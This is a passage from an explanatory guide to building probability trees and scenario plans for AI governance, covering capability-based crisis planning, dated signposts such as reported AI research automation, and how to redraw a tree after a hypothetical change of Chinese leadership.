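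The number of results also depends on the limit on events, rising from eight to 11 when the limit rises from five to seven. The program can only use types of events that someone has put on its list. It seems most useful for finding paths that a writer has overlooked, but the writer still has to decide how likely those paths are.

### Covering the spread

Planners may not need to know which path is most likely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should prepare for a wide range of AI crises because nobody can predict them well. Its example is an influenza pandemic, which topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19.

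One planning method covers four kinds of threat, including loss of control over AI and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and asks three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the harm is intended. The possible combinations of answers give eight scenarios per threat, or 32 in all. Planners choose the scenarios to be as varied as possible and don't assign them probabilities. They then ask which government abilities would help in many scenarios and which would be indispensable in the worst ones.

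The pilot study tested the procedure more than the conclusions, since the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list. But the tree above supports their main argument, because its most likely paths have a probability of only 24% each. A government that prepared for just one path would have at least a 76% chance of having the wrong plan.

Leaving out probabilities also has a drawback, because it gives a path with a 4% chance as much influence as one with a 24% chance. That is reasonable when officials are checking whether anyone has the legal power to stop a dangerous model, since a gap in that power matters in any scenario. But a government choosing between two expensive programmes would need the probabilities, which Mengesha and colleagues allow planners to add later.

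### Signposts before the 2028 vote

A signpost is an observable event, chosen in advance, that shows which branch the world is entering. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that forecasts five years ahead hardly beat chance, but that looking for early signs of a scenario was still worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signposts for AI: a system that can independently complete a software project lasting several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

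A useful signpost has a date and a clear test, and the writer should decide beforehand how each answer will change the tree. Three would suit this one:

| Date | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close of the party congress, autumn 2027 | Has the party promoted an obvious successor to Xi Jinping? | Make a disputed succession less likely in the overlay | Leave the overlay as it is |
| 31 December 2027 | Has a leading AI company reported that AI does more than half of its research? | Raise the chance of early automation to 80% | Lower it to 40% |
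| 30 June 2028, after the primaries | Do both likely nominees support a verified agreement with China? | Merge the two late branches | Keep them apart, and widen the gap if only one nominee does |

The 40% comes from the forecast with a median at the end of 2028. If automation has not happened by the end of 2027, its chance of arriving before the inauguration falls from 51% to 39%, only because a year has passed.

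The companies know how much of their research AI does but may not want to publish it, and Sarma and colleagues warn that outsiders' estimates would be much less reliable. A "no" on this signpost might therefore mean only that nobody has reported otherwise. Sarma and colleagues also think yearly reviews would be too slow if AI advances quickly, so a writer should probably check the tree every quarter.

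### Redrawing the tree after an unscheduled change

An unexpected departure calls for a new tree if it changes the chance of the governance outcome by at least five percentage points. For a smaller change, a sentence in the timeline is enough. The threshold is arbitrary, but choosing it in advance stops a writer from rebuilding the story after every dramatic headline. The new tree takes four steps:

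1. Delete the paths on which the event does not happen, and scale up the rest so that they add up to 100%.
2. Update the other probabilities for the time that has passed and for anything connected with the event.
3. Estimate the governance outcome again on each remaining path, using what is now known about how the leader left and who took over.
4. Rank the questions and merge the paths again.

Suppose Xi died on 5 March 2028 and AI R&D automation had not yet happened. On the same forecast, the chance of automation before the inauguration would then be 34%. The tree's probability of an agreement with the US would fall from 28% just before the news to 21% afterwards, so the change passes the threshold.

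The most useful fork would then be the succession. If there were a 25% chance of a disputed succession, and an agreement had a 9% chance in that case and 25% otherwise, the overall chance of an agreement would still be 21%. But learning whether the succession was disputed would remove nearly four times as much uncertainty as learning who won the US election that November. The writer should move the succession from the overlay into the main tree, at least until the party has settled on a leader.
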